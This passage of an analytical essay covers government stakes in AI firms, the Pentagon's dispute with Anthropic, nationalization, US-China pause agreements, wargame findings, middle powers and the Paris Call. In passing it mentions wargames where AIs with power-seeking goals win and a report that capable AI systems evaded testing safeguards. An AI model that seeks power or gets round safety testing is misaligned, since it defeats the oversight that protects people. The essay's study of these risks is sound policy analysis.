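Such a government has to regulate a company that it also profits from. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises this conflict about a much smaller holding. A larger stake gives the government more power to order a delay for safety reasons, but it also increases the government's financial loss if the delay lowers the company's value. If a delay cut that value by $20 billion, a government with 5% of the shares would lose $1 billion, and one with 51% would lose $10.2 billion.

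The US government has been interested in smaller stakes than that. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, paying with grants it had already awarded. In June 2026 President Donald Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to go further.

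By July OpenAI was in early talks about giving the Trump administration a 5% stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* put the proposed donation at 1% to 5%. The shares would go into a "Public Wealth Fund" that would pass some of the returns from AI to citizens without using taxpayers' money. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake.

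OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that a public stake is the best way to share the benefits of AI. It could also earn goodwill from a government that was already talking about taking shares. A 5% holding normally carries little control, so this proposal is closer to trading cooperation for favorable regulation than to the majority stake in the game, except that the company would offer shares in return for the favor.

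### Forcing a company to cooperate

A government can also direct a company's work without owning any of it. The main American law for this is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defense and to fill them ahead of other orders. It also lets the government demand information from companies and pay them to expand production. The first Trump administration used the Act to increase the supply of medical goods during the COVID-19 pandemic (Fortune, 2026). In 2023 the Biden administration used it to make AI developers report on their most powerful models, a requirement that Trump revoked in January 2025.

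Gruetzemacher and colleagues say the Defense Production Act effectively lets federal agencies nationalize firms or take control of their operations. This seems too strong. The original law included a power to seize property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The president's power is now closer to requiring firms to accept government contracts.

US teams in Intelligence Rising very rarely invoked the Act. The threat of invoking it could still have influenced some games, and if a company gave in, facilitators would have had no invocation to record.

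The Pentagon made such a threat on February 24, 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday evening to allow the military unrestricted use of the company's AI. Otherwise, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), the Pentagon would either cut ties and declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or use the Act to make the company tailor its model to the military's needs. The label forces military contractors to cut ties with a company, and Fortune described it as reserved for firms from hostile countries, such as China's Huawei.

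These threats are hard to reconcile, because the label implies that Anthropic's AI is too risky for military suppliers to use, while an order under the Act would imply that the military needs it. Reports also differed on what the order would require. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) described a threat to use the existing software without the company's agreement. That resembles an ordinary order under the Act, in which the government buys something the company already makes. An order to train a different model would go further, and it is much less clear that a court would allow it.

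Anthropic kept refusing to let its products be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and in March the Pentagon applied the label. The company says this has cost it billions of dollars in business. In August a federal judge in California found that the label was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and was not based on any credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*.

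A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion on September 25, by two votes to one. The majority accepted that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse thought in November that the court probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

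A facilitator can settle a company's legal challenge with one dice roll. In Anthropic's case, judges were still disagreeing six months after the designation, and the company was losing business while it waited. A government may be able to do a lot of damage to a company before any court decides whether the government's actions were legal.

The Pentagon's choice is also missing from the facilitators' list of recurring strategies. US teams in the game tried to draw their companies closer by persuasion, payment or takeover. The Pentagon pushed a leading company away, which is easier for a government that has other suppliers. In an exercise with only one American company, the US team would have been unlikely to do this because it would have lost its only source of advanced AI.

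### Full nationalization and the problem of coordination

In a full nationalization, the government takes ownership or complete control of a company or its research. It may offer the owners compensation and the staff a well-funded project, or it may order them to comply. The government then makes the decisions about deployment, which a partnership often leaves to the company.

Courts can block a nationalization. President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later. An AI lab is also harder to take over than a steel mill in one respect, because much of its value lies in what its researchers know, and they can resign. If a government seizes the lab's computers but loses the researchers, it may slow down its own side.

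Gruetzemacher and colleagues nevertheless conclude that nationalization, especially alongside international agreements, is the most effective solution to the coordination problem and gives teams the best chance of winning. They think nationalization largely explains why China had more success at home in working toward safe, radically transformative AI.

A government that nationalizes a company no longer has to bargain with it, but it still faces the rival country. In Intelligence Rising, more than one team often reaches radically transformative AI on the final turn. Each team then rolls separately for safety, and the story ends badly if any of the systems is unsafe. If each system independently had a 70% chance of being safe, two teams would have a 49% chance of avoiding that ending.

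| Who deploys a system | Number of systems | Chance that all are safe |
|---|---|---|
| Two governments and two companies, separately | 4 | 24% |
| Two national projects | 2 | 49% |
| One joint project | 1 | 70% |

If all four teams would otherwise have deployed their own systems, nationalizing both companies doubles the chance of a good ending. Two rival national projects would still each need about an 84% chance of being safe to match one joint project at 70%. If only the two companies were going to deploy, nationalization replaces two company projects with two national ones, so the chance of a good ending stays at 49% unless the governments are more careful than the companies.

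The facilitators' own cases point to the same weakness. In a small number of games, nationalization came with an agreement between states, but deception could still undo it. When that happened, global stability dropped sharply and the game ended in cyberattacks or military conflict. State ownership did not stop governments from deceiving each other, and it may have made deception easier, because a nationalized lab has no independent management that might object or warn the other side.

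It is also unclear whether nationalization caused the better results in China. People playing the Chinese government tended to prioritize AI safety, and Chinese companies were the easiest to nationalize. State control and cautious players therefore tended to appear together, so the facilitators' recollections aren't enough to separate their effects. A fairer test would give two groups of players the same cautious instructions and let only one group nationalize companies.

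In the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed, no team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team that choice in almost every game. A government that owned its lab could have chosen to delay without a company's permission.

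## Joint projects and agreements between rivals

A government that has taken over its own AI companies still has to deal with a rival country's. If it doesn't want to race or attack, it can seek an agreement. Four kinds come up in AI exercises: sharing safety research, pausing development, building one system together, and promising that the winner will leave the loser's political system alone.

| Agreement | Problem it tries to solve | What would make it hold |
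|---|---|---|
| Shared safety research | A rival's unsafe AI harms everyone | Publication, which nobody can take back |
| Pause | AI becomes more capable faster than safety work can keep up | Inspections of chips and data centers |
| Joint development | Each separate system is another chance of disaster | Shared control, with no private project close behind |
| Autonomy guarantee | The loser may attack to avoid domination | Limits that the winner can't remove after winning |

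Sharing safety research requires the least trust. In Intelligence Rising, one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad outcome for everyone, so a team benefits when its rivals use its safety results. Companies in the game sometimes coordinated their safety research, and players representing the Chinese government raised the subject with US companies. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues think some labs and states will probably get far ahead of others in safety research. A lab may keep its results private because they would reveal how to make AI more capable. Its rivals may overlook published work, lack the skill to apply it, or run out of time to adapt it to a different system.

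Sharing also lets a team benefit from research it didn't pay for. Suppose a safety project costs 4 and is worth 3 to each of four teams. Together they would gain 12, but no team will pay for it alone. If it is worth 5 to each team, one team has reason to pay for it even if the others contribute nothing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that labs and states will contribute equally, but they think these agreements are worth having as long as at least one party funds the research.

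A pause gives researchers time to check that existing AI is safe before anyone builds something more capable. But it is hard to maintain, because a team that secretly keeps working gains ground on every team that stops.

Joint development reduces that temptation if it brings the leading researchers into one project, and it means only one system has to be safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compare the idea to the Large Hadron Collider and the International Space Station. Neither offered a decisive military advantage to a partner that took the results. An AI project could, so its partners would have more reason to copy the work and finish it at home. Each side's gain therefore depends on whether inspectors would catch a partner doing that.

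### How agreements broke down

Players agreed to slow down or to develop radically transformative AI jointly in only a few Intelligence Rising games. In those games, at least one party usually broke the agreement, openly or in secret. The defector tended to have a lot of research capacity. This makes sense because a team that can't build the most advanced AI gains little by cheating.

The game's optional defection check, in which the facilitator secretly asks each party whether it is complying, is designed to bring out cheating on agreements. In a typical case, the US and China lead the negotiation of a treaty and the companies support it, so the treaty holds only if all four parties comply. If each party independently has a 16% chance of cheating, at least one will cheat about half the time, so frequent defections don't show that most players are dishonest. The check may also encourage cheating,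 because the facilitator tells players who had never considered it that it is possible and how hard it would be.

In one example from the study, the team playing Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI capabilities until all the safety research is complete, then secretly advances them anyway. Teams in most games behaved similarly, using underhanded tactics in private while publicly criticizing other teams' bad behavior.

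If a company cheats on a treaty, it puts its government in an awkward position, since the government may have signed in good faith and kept its own promises. China, for example, would still see an American company breaking the treaty. A government therefore needs a way to inspect its own companies before it can promise another country anything about them.

The facilitators also found that when the US presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, other states could no longer rely on the trust and agreements they had built up. How bad this was depended on how the players portrayed the new president. Since the US team faces an election every second turn, a Chinese player has reason to doubt any American promise that must last more than four years.

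Many races ended in hurried negotiations, which usually failed to find terms that both states could accept. When the teams did draft an agreement in time, one of them often defected. In a repeated race model, the threat of later punishment can keep countries careful, but on the final turn of an exercise there is no later turn in which to punish anyone. Real governments would face a similar final turn if the first country to deploy radically transformative AI gained a permanent advantage, even though their competition has no scheduled end.

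Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the best chance lies in recognizing the problem early, building trust over years, and then signing treaties with strong verification.

### Early pauses and late refusals

The facilitators report that pausing development before reaching radically transformative AI often prevented a catastrophe in their games. Yet no team that reached it delayed deployment for safety reasons. It seems odd that players would see the value of a pause but refuse one when the danger was greatest.

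Teams that pause early can stop together, but the facilitator's last-minute offer goes to the team about to deploy, which may have to wait alone while its rival goes ahead.

Suppose, for illustration, that two teams are ready to deploy systems that are each 70% likely to be safe, and that a delay would raise this to 90%. A good outcome is worth 50 to each team if they deploy at the same time but only 20 to a team whose rival deployed first, and a disaster is worth 0.

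- **Both deploy now:** both systems are safe 49% of the time, so each team expects 24.5.
- **One team delays alone:** the chance that both systems are safe rises to 63%, but the team that waited expects only 12.6.
- **Both teams paused earlier:** both systems are safe 81% of the time, and each team expects 40.5.

A player could therefore favor an early pause and refuse a late delay without being inconsistent. Both teams could also agree at the last minute to wait and get the same 40.5, but they would have to negotiate and verify that agreement in the most rushed part of the game.

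The evidence that early pauses help is weaker than it looks. Groups that agree on a pause are probably more cautious and better at cooperating than other groups, and might have done well without one. The facilitators also help decide how safe a system is, so their belief that extra time helps could affect the result. They concede that the caution of groups that pause is perhaps less realistic than the rest of the play.

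### What the loser keeps

An agreement on safety doesn't settle who will be in charge afterwards. Gruetzemacher and colleagues frequently saw a leading team do thorough safety work and still end up in a disaster, because a state that was behind started a conflict. That state feared that a working AI would let its adversary permanently impose its values on everyone else, whether or not it also worried that the AI would malfunction.

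In an autonomy guarantee, rivals agree before anyone finishes radically transformative AI that the winner will let other states keep their governments and values. A state that believes the promise has less reason to attack as the leader approaches deployment. The facilitators came to think that the best outcomes often require such guarantees, especially if a single AI system is likely to dominate.

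Over the years, the games also made them more comfortable with the idea of China winning, particularly if Western states kept their autonomy. They live in the UK and the US and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, but they considered a safe Chinese victory far better than a global catastrophe.

The winner of an AI race can break promises it made to its rivals. Suppose China agrees that, if it builds advanced AI first, Western states may still build their own. Once China has won, it may be strong enough to stop them. Countries usually keep treaties partly because the other side can retaliate, and the loser of the race might no longer be able to.

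The rivals would therefore have to make the promise binding before the race ends. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest building technical limits into the AI systems and having outsiders check that developers have done so. Each country would be letting its main rival examine its most sensitive security technology, a step they call unprecedented. An autonomy guarantee may thus need more intrusive inspections than a pause, since inspectors can verify much of a pause by checking whether chips are running.

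The parties would also have to agree on what autonomy means. If the loser may use only the winner's AI, an American using a Chinese system might find that it follows Chinese censorship rules. Some states would have to give up current aims. The facilitators say that China's position on Taiwan and Russia's attempts to annex territory could prevent a deal.

The facilitators argue for these guarantees mainly by citing games that went badly without one. They don't report how many games included a guarantee, or how often a state that was behind trusted one enough to call off an attack.

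### A pause proposed by the US, and one proposed by China

Two games of the AI Futures exercise suggest that an agreement depends heavily on who wants it. One person who played in both games described them, under rules against identifying the other participants.

In the earlier game, the US president was much more competent and much more worried about AI than the participant would expect in reality. The US led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible. China made a counterproposal but couldn't persuade even Brazil to support it. The pause held, and the humans won easily.

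In the later game, called "Optimal China", China was the competent and worried player instead. The Chinese government considered both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable, while the leading labs, the safety community and Europe behaved roughly as the participants expected them to in real life. China worked hard on safety and put its resources into closing the gap in computing power, but it never got a pause, and the AIs won easily.

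Negotiators explain this kind of difference by looking at each side's best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA), which is what that side would get if the talks failed. A side should reject any deal worse than its BATNA. Without a deal, the US would race, probably win, and accept some risk of losing control of the AI, while China would probably lose.

Suppose a good future is worth 100, the US has a 90% chance of winning a race, and the winner takes everything. An agreement would remove the risk of disaster and divide the 100 between the US and its rival. A worried country thinks a race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster, and an unworried country ignores the risk.

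| | Least the US accepts | Least China accepts | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the US is worried | 45 | 10 | 45 |
| Only China is worried | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Only China is worried, and it rejects US dominance | 90 | 20 | Nothing |

Worry about a disaster makes more difference to the country that expects to win, because that country has more to lose. When only the US is worried, it can offer China anything from 10 to 55 and still benefit. When only China is worried, it could get a slowdown by accepting between 5 and 10, which amounts to American dominance. The government in the "Optimal China" game had ruled that out, so its minimum here is 20.

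Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, replied that China could have played more boldly by pushing harder for a deal early on. He agreed that China's position was difficult and wanted to try the scenario again. In the example above, if China convinced the US that a race had a 25% chance of ending in disaster, the least the US would accept would fall from 90 to 67.5. That would leave 12.5 to bargain over, even if China still insisted on 20. But the scenario began only about nine months before superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, so China had little time to change anyone's mind.

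Two games are too few to establish how likely such a deal is. The AI in the "Optimal China" game also happened to draw goals that strongly inclined it to seek power. A different draw might have led to a better ending for the humans even without a pause.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, a detailed proposal for a deal between the US and China. It is a fictional history in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction.

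Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the main premise is that American leaders make only good decisions, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart them when they would benefit from doing so. China agrees to the deal because it also fears losing control of AI, and because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie.

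According to *Executive summary*, by the pseudonymous blogger hardlyworking1, each country publicly declares its computing infrastructure, and the world temporarily stops training new models. After long negotiations, training resumes under joint rules. Alexander writes that the US and China then jointly control the supply of new chips, track down existing ones, and move them to data centers that both sides can inspect. Companies keep building their own models, but only up to a capability limit that the two countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and use it to work on making more advanced AI safe.

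Plan A combines three of the four kinds of agreement. It begins with a pause, makes companies publish their research, and lets other countries catch up so that no winner can dominate them. It leaves out the fourth, a single joint system. AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* treats a "CERN for AI", in which one international project stays well ahead of all others, as a competing proposal.

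The deal is designed for countries that expect each other to cheat. Its designers estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox's *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), based on an interview with Kokotajlo, puts the initial cost of verification hardware at under $10 billion. Kokotajlo expects hundreds of officials on each side to be in constant contact, much as American and Soviet staff were during the Second World War, when the Soviets were also spying on the Manhattan Project.

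If the deal collapsed, the world could be worse off than before, because countries would have spent years building more chips. Kokotajlo thinks a renewed race could start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. Plan A would therefore make the new data centers easy to destroy. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's data centers, or both could build in third countries, with American data centers in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, a broken treaty often led directly to conflict.

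The hidden 1.5% of chips could still support a secret project. The AI Futures Project gives such a project less than a 10% chance of winning and concludes that it wouldn't be worth attempting. One reader objected that China could benefit from signing and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would slow America down. The objection seems right but incomplete. Even a small chance of a decisive advantage can be worth pursuing if cheating has little downside, so the deal depends on what happens to a cheater that gets caught.

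Inspecting data centers also works only while dangerous AI needs a lot of chips. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter wanted to restrict the publication of AI research and have the US and China place officials in each other's labs. Another pointed out that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient method, and each could run it in secret. Publishing everything, as Plan A proposes, would prevent the two governments from having exclusive access but could give the method to everyone else.

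Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that verification doesn't solve the bargaining problem. China would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. In the bargaining example, this is the case where the two sides' minimum demands add up to more than 100.

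A defender of the plan in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* accepts that China would have less reason to want an agreement if it caught up, but replies that the US would then have more. Kokotajlo has also changed his mind and now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress and would slow down too. The US would give up some speed before getting anything in return, which is easier to justify if its leaders already think racing is too dangerous.

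People also disagree about how long a pause should last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty, which countries would adopt in stages, for a delay that could last decades. Plan A warns that a complete halt could collapse before anyone had made good use of the time. Alexander points to the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and to the New START treaty between the US and Russia, which expired in 2026. A longer halt also gives a secret project more time to succeed.

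The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

### What Plan A's authors credit to exercises

The AI Futures Project runs exercises, and the successful American pause took place in a scenario much like Plan A. However, nothing in the Plan A announcement, Alexander's introduction, or Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the interview attributes the plan to an exercise or describes anything learned from one.

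The AI 2040 group does credit "scenario scrutiny", which Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040* describes as testing a policy by writing out in detail how it might work. In its list of further work, the group says that nobody has "gamed out" rival plans in as much depth, again referring to writing a scenario. Writing exposed at least one flaw. The group wanted the US and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI that could program as well as the best humans, then realized that much of the technology for verifying a pause didn't exist yet. They added a crash program earlier in the story to develop it.

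Exercises may still have influenced the plan. The AI Futures Project lists tabletop exercises among the duties of its managing director, Lauren Mangla. Thomas Larsen, the plan's lead author, works in the same small group. But there is no public record of a provision that began as a player's move.

The successful game also provides little independent support for the plan, because it started with the same unusually wise American president. A group could test that premise by casting someone with White House experience as president, without instructing them to worry about AI. The paper's open questions include how the Chinese Communist Party would view the deal, and whether governments would more readily accept a version with less than total transparency.

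## Middle powers, outside publics and AI systems as additional players

Brazil refused to back China's counterproposal in the AI Futures pause game because, like China's other economic partners, it was afraid to oppose the US. Brazil is a middle power, a country with real influence but no leading AI developer. A two-country race model leaves out Brazil's refusal because only the two racing countries make choices in it.

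To include Brazil, a modeler has to add a player, which changes a model more than adding a move does. If two countries in a race each choose Baseline or Accelerated, there are four possible outcomes. If one of them can also choose sabotage, there are six. If Brazil joins instead, and can either back China's terms or stay out, there are eight. The modeler also has to work out what Brazil wants in order to assign it a payoff in each of the eight.

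Players can also form alliances. Two countries can form only one, but three can form any of three pairs or an alliance of all three. With n players there are 2^n − n − 1 possible alliances, which is 11 for four players and 1,013 for ten.

A country needs to be a separate player in the model only if its choice depends on what others do, as Brazil's would if China could win it over with a better offer. If Brazil would follow the US whatever anyone offered it, the modeler could leave it out and count its trade and votes as part of American strength.

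### How a small country can become decisive

Game theorists study the influence of small members with weighted voting games, in which each member has a weight and a group succeeds if its members' weights add up to at least some threshold. Suppose three blocs, A, B and C, control all the world's AI chips, and a slowdown will hold only if the blocs that join it control at least 51% of them. A bloc is essential to a successful group if the group would fall below 51% without it. The table uses invented shares.

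| Shares of A, B and C | Groups that reach 51 | Number of groups to which each is essential |
|---|---|---|
| 45, 30, 25 | Any two, or all three | A 2, B 2, C 2 |
| 50, 27, 23 | A with B, A with C, or all three | A 3, B 1, C 1 |
| 55, 25, 20 | A alone, or any group that includes A | A 4, B 0, C 0 |

In the top row, the smallest bloc matters as much as the largest, because each bloc needs one partner and any partner will do. In the bottom row, the smallest bloc doesn't matter at all, although its share is only five points lower. The middle row is between these cases, because A can't succeed alone but B and C can't succeed without A.

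The lawyer John Banzhaf used this way of counting in 1965 to show that some members of a county board in New York State had votes that could never change a result. A middle power at an AI summit could also have a vote that never changes the outcome.

The table assumes that any two blocs are willing to work together. If B and C are too afraid of A to join forces, their group can't form, so the top row gives the same counts as the middle one and A has become more powerful without gaining any chips. This is roughly what happened to China's counterproposal when Brazil and others wouldn't risk offending the US.

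A player's importance can also change during a game. Taiwan has no leading AI developer, but it makes most of the world's advanced chips. In the "Optimal China" game, missile strikes on data centers destroyed much of the world's computing power, and Taiwan became even more important. To see why, suppose the world starts with as many chips as Taiwan makes in 40 months, so a month of production adds 2.5% to the total. If the strikes destroy three quarters of the chips, a month of production adds 10% to what remains.

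### Why outsiders seldom changed the result

The evidence from actual games is discouraging for middle powers. In the first 30 or so free-form games, Avin and colleagues tried many roles, including advocacy groups, think tanks, academics, the EU and the UN. They found that roles without an AI lab or authority over one seldom changed the result.

This finding is less conclusive than it sounds because the facilitator of a free-form game decides whether a UN resolution changes anyone's behavior. A facilitator who considers the UN weak will usually portray it that way. And once the designers had left these actors out of the standard teams, they had few chances to do better in later games.

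The early games took place between 2017 and 2019, before the US restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. The US then needed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their exports too. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a facilitator today would probably give a Dutch player more to do.

Even when a game has no roles for outsiders, their concerns still come up. According to Gruetzemacher and Avin (2024), a preprint of the 43-game study, at least one actor champions safety in almost every game. But a president who champions safety also has to win an election and worry about a rival, which an independent advocate wouldn't have to do.

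Brazil's refusal in the AI Futures game may have been the facilitator's prediction of what Brazil would do, rather than the decision of a player whom China had tried to persuade. The usual format has no seat for Brazil, and the facilitator plays everyone without a seat.

It was a reasonable prediction. Suppose each country that backs the counterproposal gains 10 if it succeeds, but loses 4 to US tariffs either way. Brazil should then join only if it thinks the chance of success is above 40%. China's other partners are making the same calculation, and the chance of success depends on how many of them join. If each expects the others to stay out, they will all stay out, even though together they might have succeeded and gained 6 each.

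Some treaties reduce this risk by taking effect only after enough countries have joined. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had to be ratified by industrialized countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The US accounted for about 36% and refused to take part, so the treaty couldn't take effect without Russia, which accounted for about 17%. In May 2004, the EU agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and Russia ratified the protocol that November. A similar clause in an AI agreement would mean no country had to slow down alone, though the US could still punish the first countries to sign.

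### What outsiders achieved in Warsaw

*AGI animals wargame* describes an animal-welfare exercise in Warsaw that included many more outsiders. Participants played farming companies, makers of meat substitutes, animal advocates, funders and the media, as well as governments and AI labs. In the scenario, which began in January 2029, China was introducing Golden Wing, an AI system for raising caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa.

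The EU blocked imports of Golden Wing chicken on regulatory grounds, and China offered a cage-free version to get into the European market. This is probably the clearest case in any of these exercises of a third party getting a concession from a leading AI power. It worked because the EU controlled access to a market China wanted. Boycotts can also prompt imitation, as when the US refused the chicken too and American farming companies responded by building similar systems.

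When the US tightened its controls on chip exports in this game, China expanded its own production and signed a deal with the EU for chip components. The EU, a middle power, thus helped the country that was behind in the AI race, whereas proposals for middle-power coalitions usually assume that these countries would slow the race down.

Appeals to the public did much worse. Advocates ran huge campaigns against Golden Wing in several African regions, but they had almost no effect on consumers, who got cheap and plentiful meat from Golden Wing. In countries where people feared war, unemployment or higher prices, they cared more about food security than animal welfare.

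Advocates had more success with people inside the AI industry. They organized a strike by vegan employees of a major AI company over the use of its technology in farming, and it worked briefly. Then US labs announced that they had built AGI. AI could now do the strikers' jobs, so they lost their leverage, and the US government ordered the company to fire them. Other sympathetic employees had become very rich by then and gave the movement hundreds of millions of dollars, thanks to relationships funders had built early on.

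One coalition, between farm animal welfare groups and animal rights groups, formed early and held together. It became essential when major funders stopped supporting the rights groups and the US government revoked or froze some organizations' nonprofit status. The coalition helped the movement survive, but it didn't change government policy or the AI race. An agreement to pause AI collapsed soon after the players reached it, and by the last turn the world seemed close to war.

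Additional players also create new kinds of unexpected events. In the game, a frustrated donor tried to assassinate the US president, and some of the media and public treated the attacker as a kind of hero. One participant said afterwards that rogue actors had large but unpredictable effects.

All of this comes from one game, and the organizers describe their starting forecast as amateur. They noticed that every run of the exercise had ended in a US-China confrontation. This is weak evidence that outsiders can't prevent one, because the AI 2027 exercise they adapted already centers on that rivalry.

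### One seat for a whole public

Exercises often give a large and divided group a single role. In Adler's simulation, one person played the entire AI safety community. In the usual AI Futures format, the press and the public share a role.

A single player can decide in a minute that "the public" will demand a pause. Real opponents of AI development would first have to find one another, agree on a demand and keep enough people involved. The Warsaw exercise showed some of this work because different people played the advocates and their funders, and the funders withdrew support from some of the groups, which can't happen when one player represents the whole movement.

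Having one player represent the public can also make it too weak. Suppose a million people each have a 1% chance of joining a protest. On average, 10,000 of them will turn up, and the protest can grow as others see it. A player who treats the public as one cautious person might decide that nobody protests.

A government or company that wants the public's help also has to choose what to tell people. In table-top exercises that RAND Europe ran with officials, participants preferred giving specific, practical information to those most exposed to an attack over issuing broad warnings or staying silent. A leak to the public can't be targeted this way, because the leaker can't control who uses the information.

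### Officials who discussed coalitions without forming one

Two sets of exercises put middle powers at the center. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe a workshop in Ottawa on March 26, 2025. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives considered five scenarios for 2030. In the mildest, AI progress stalls. The others include a single country controlling a superintelligence and a superintelligence that nobody controls.

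This was a discussion, so there was no opposing team to accept or reject a Canadian proposal. Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that avoiding the worst global risks will probably require cooperation among all the governments with authority over the most advanced AI companies. If the leading AI powers won't cooperate yet, Cass-Beggs and da Mota want other governments to build the foundations of agreements those powers could join later.

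Their conclusion implies a threshold much harder to meet than 51%. If every government with a leading AI company has to take part, each of them has a veto, and no coalition of other countries can replace one that refuses. Other countries can still make joining easier, for instance by developing tests and negotiating rules in advance. An exercise with opposing teams could have explored whether Washington or Beijing would then join.

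The RAND Europe exercises took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded the company that made it.

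FlowGPT gave these countries authority over a leading AI developer, which middle powers usually lack. The officials found this authority awkward to use because acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a strategic asset, and they had no independent way to judge how dangerous the model was. They wanted the state to use its funding and contracts to get more information from developers.

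In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Anyone could download it and run it on their own computers. The government's influence over FlowGPT's developer no longer helped, so officials needed to work with other countries. They debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a few trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. They found international negotiations too slow for the crisis and wanted arrangements that governments could activate quickly.

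Each group played only its own government, so no group could test whether allies would help. The public record on middle-power coalitions in AI exercises is therefore mostly proposals. The successes in Warsaw came from a large market and from alliances among advocates. No published account of an exercise describes a coalition of middle powers that changed the course of the race.

### The Paris Call

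Outside the exercises, middle powers have begun to organize. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on September 21, warned that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission supported the appeal, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). They asked for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and possibly an international body to oversee them.

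Seven weeks later, on November 9, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries as signers: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. The declaration stayed open to new endorsements, and by the next day Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, including Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. It listed nine companies, without the Japanese firm Sakana AI, which had been on the earlier list.

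The companies promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to build ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training. They also agreed to support outside evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all the signers agreed to share information and early warnings about serious incidents.

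The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, though US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The French safety group CeSIA said the agreement lacked enforcement power, and the signers set no shared limits on risk. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text call for quick results on verification, but the Canadian text doesn't use the word. The declaration doesn't set up the inspections of chips and data centers that a pause would need.

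The Paris Call comes close to what Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommended, since the leading AI powers can join later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it with foreign governments, while their own government stayed out. Neither the Ottawa report's recommendations nor the two-country models include such a move, and a two-country model would count these companies as part of the American side. A middle power that can't persuade Washington can still deal with American companies, which presumably want to sell to its citizens.

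The missing signatures matter more for some promises than others. If Google and Meta kept training while their competitors paused, the pause would probably collapse. But a warning about a dangerous incident helps whoever receives it, even if only two governments exchange warnings. Most of the promises in the Paris Call are like this and don't need a minimum number of signatories to be useful. The agreement may do some good without the leading powers, but it can't stop them from racing.

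### An AI that reacts

Race models usually treat a dangerous AI as a hazard rather than a player. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, the chance of disaster is fixed once the winner builds its AI. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise has rogue AI agents, but the designers wrote the agents' actions in advance, whereas an AI player can respond to what the humans do.

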